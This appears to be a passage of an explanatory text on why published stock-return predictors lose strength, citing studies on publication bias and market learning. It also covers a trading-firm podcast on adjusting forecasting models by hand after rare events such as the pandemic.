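Later researchers have confirmed the decline but disagree about its causes. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, reproduced 207 predictors and found that 74% of the original return remained in the first three years after the original samples ended. In several studies, returns fell by roughly half over longer periods. Chen and Zimmermann estimate that selective publication accounts for only 10% to 15% of the original returns.

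Chen and Zimmermann also dispute the conclusion of Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020) that most such predictors fail to replicate. They count only about 26% of the strategies in that paper as clearly significant in the original studies, so many of the "failures" had never been claimed as successes. The objection seems fair, but it doesn't show that an investor could have profited from the predictors after costs.

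*Anomalies Across the Globe* (Jacobs and Müller, 2020) studied 241 predictors of stock returns in 39 markets. The United States was the only market where returns reliably fell after the predictors were published. A better explanation for this difference is that fewer traders could exploit the patterns in other markets, since overfitting alone would not account for it.

The strongest evidence against the publication theory comes from *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022). The paper used a computer to search 29,000 accounting ratios for any that had predicted returns, without relying on theory. After the original sample periods, published predictors kept 53% of their return and the ratios found by computer kept 51%. Ratios that nobody had written about declined about as much as published ones, so the publication of a particular predictor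 can't fully explain its decline.

Traders following published research could still be part of the cause. Many of the best ratios the computer found concerned investment, share issues and other themes that academics did publish on, so those traders would have affected both the published patterns and the computer's. The timing also suggests some wider change. Ratios that worked best from 1963 to 1980 kept their full returns on average from 1981 to 2004, but from 2005 their returns were only 40% as large as at first. Chen and colleagues mention the rise of the internet and learning from academic papers as possible causes.

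The returns roughly halved, but how much of that was due to publication is unsettled. Either way, a trader can't treat h as fixed, because it rises as more people find the pattern.

The predictors also weakened without reversing, which makes it harder to say when one has ended. A trader with costs of 0.3% a month would have made money on the average predictor before publication and lost money afterwards, even though the predictor still predicted returns.

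Noticing this decline from one predictor could take 30 years. If its monthly returns have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the drop from 0.582% to 0.264% would equal two standard errors only after about 356 months. McLean and Pontiff could measure the decline because they pooled 97 predictors, most of which were only weakly related. The phone company can notice a change much more easily with its 15-day test.

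### Adjusting a model after a rare event

Traders therefore can't always wait for outcomes. Jane Street's *Finding Signal in the Noise* (2025) is another interview from the trading firm's podcast, with In Young Cho, who helps lead its machine-learning research. Ron Minsky, again the interviewer, argues that markets remove their own regularities, so what remains in the data looks more and more like noise. Cho agrees and recalls that Minsky calls markets "anti inductive", meaning that past patterns are less likely to continue because people have learned them.

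Cho adds that markets often change for other reasons, and that something like a financial crisis seems to happen about once a year. An event such as the pandemic may have no earlier example to train on. If the model is simple and its users understand why an effect exists, they may know which way the event should change it and be confident enough to adjust a coefficient by hand. With a large model that mixes many inputs, they usually can't do this and must rely on strict testing with data the model has not seen. Minsky notes that people can get better at such adjustments, because rare events have something in common even if each one is new.

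Cho and Minsky describe experience from one firm and give no figures on how well the adjustments worked. Hand-tuning can also go wrong, particularly when people are guessing during a crisis. Still, it could help with the phone company's small model. On the day after the last coded contract ends, an analyst could give customers with the code the same predicted rates as everyone else, 17% with a complaint and 3.7% without. The true rates a year later are 12% and 2%, so the correction is rough but far better than the old predictions of 50% and 39%. In a neural network where the same pattern is spread across the start date, tariff and discount, nobody would know which weights to change, so the company would do better to switch to its fallback model.
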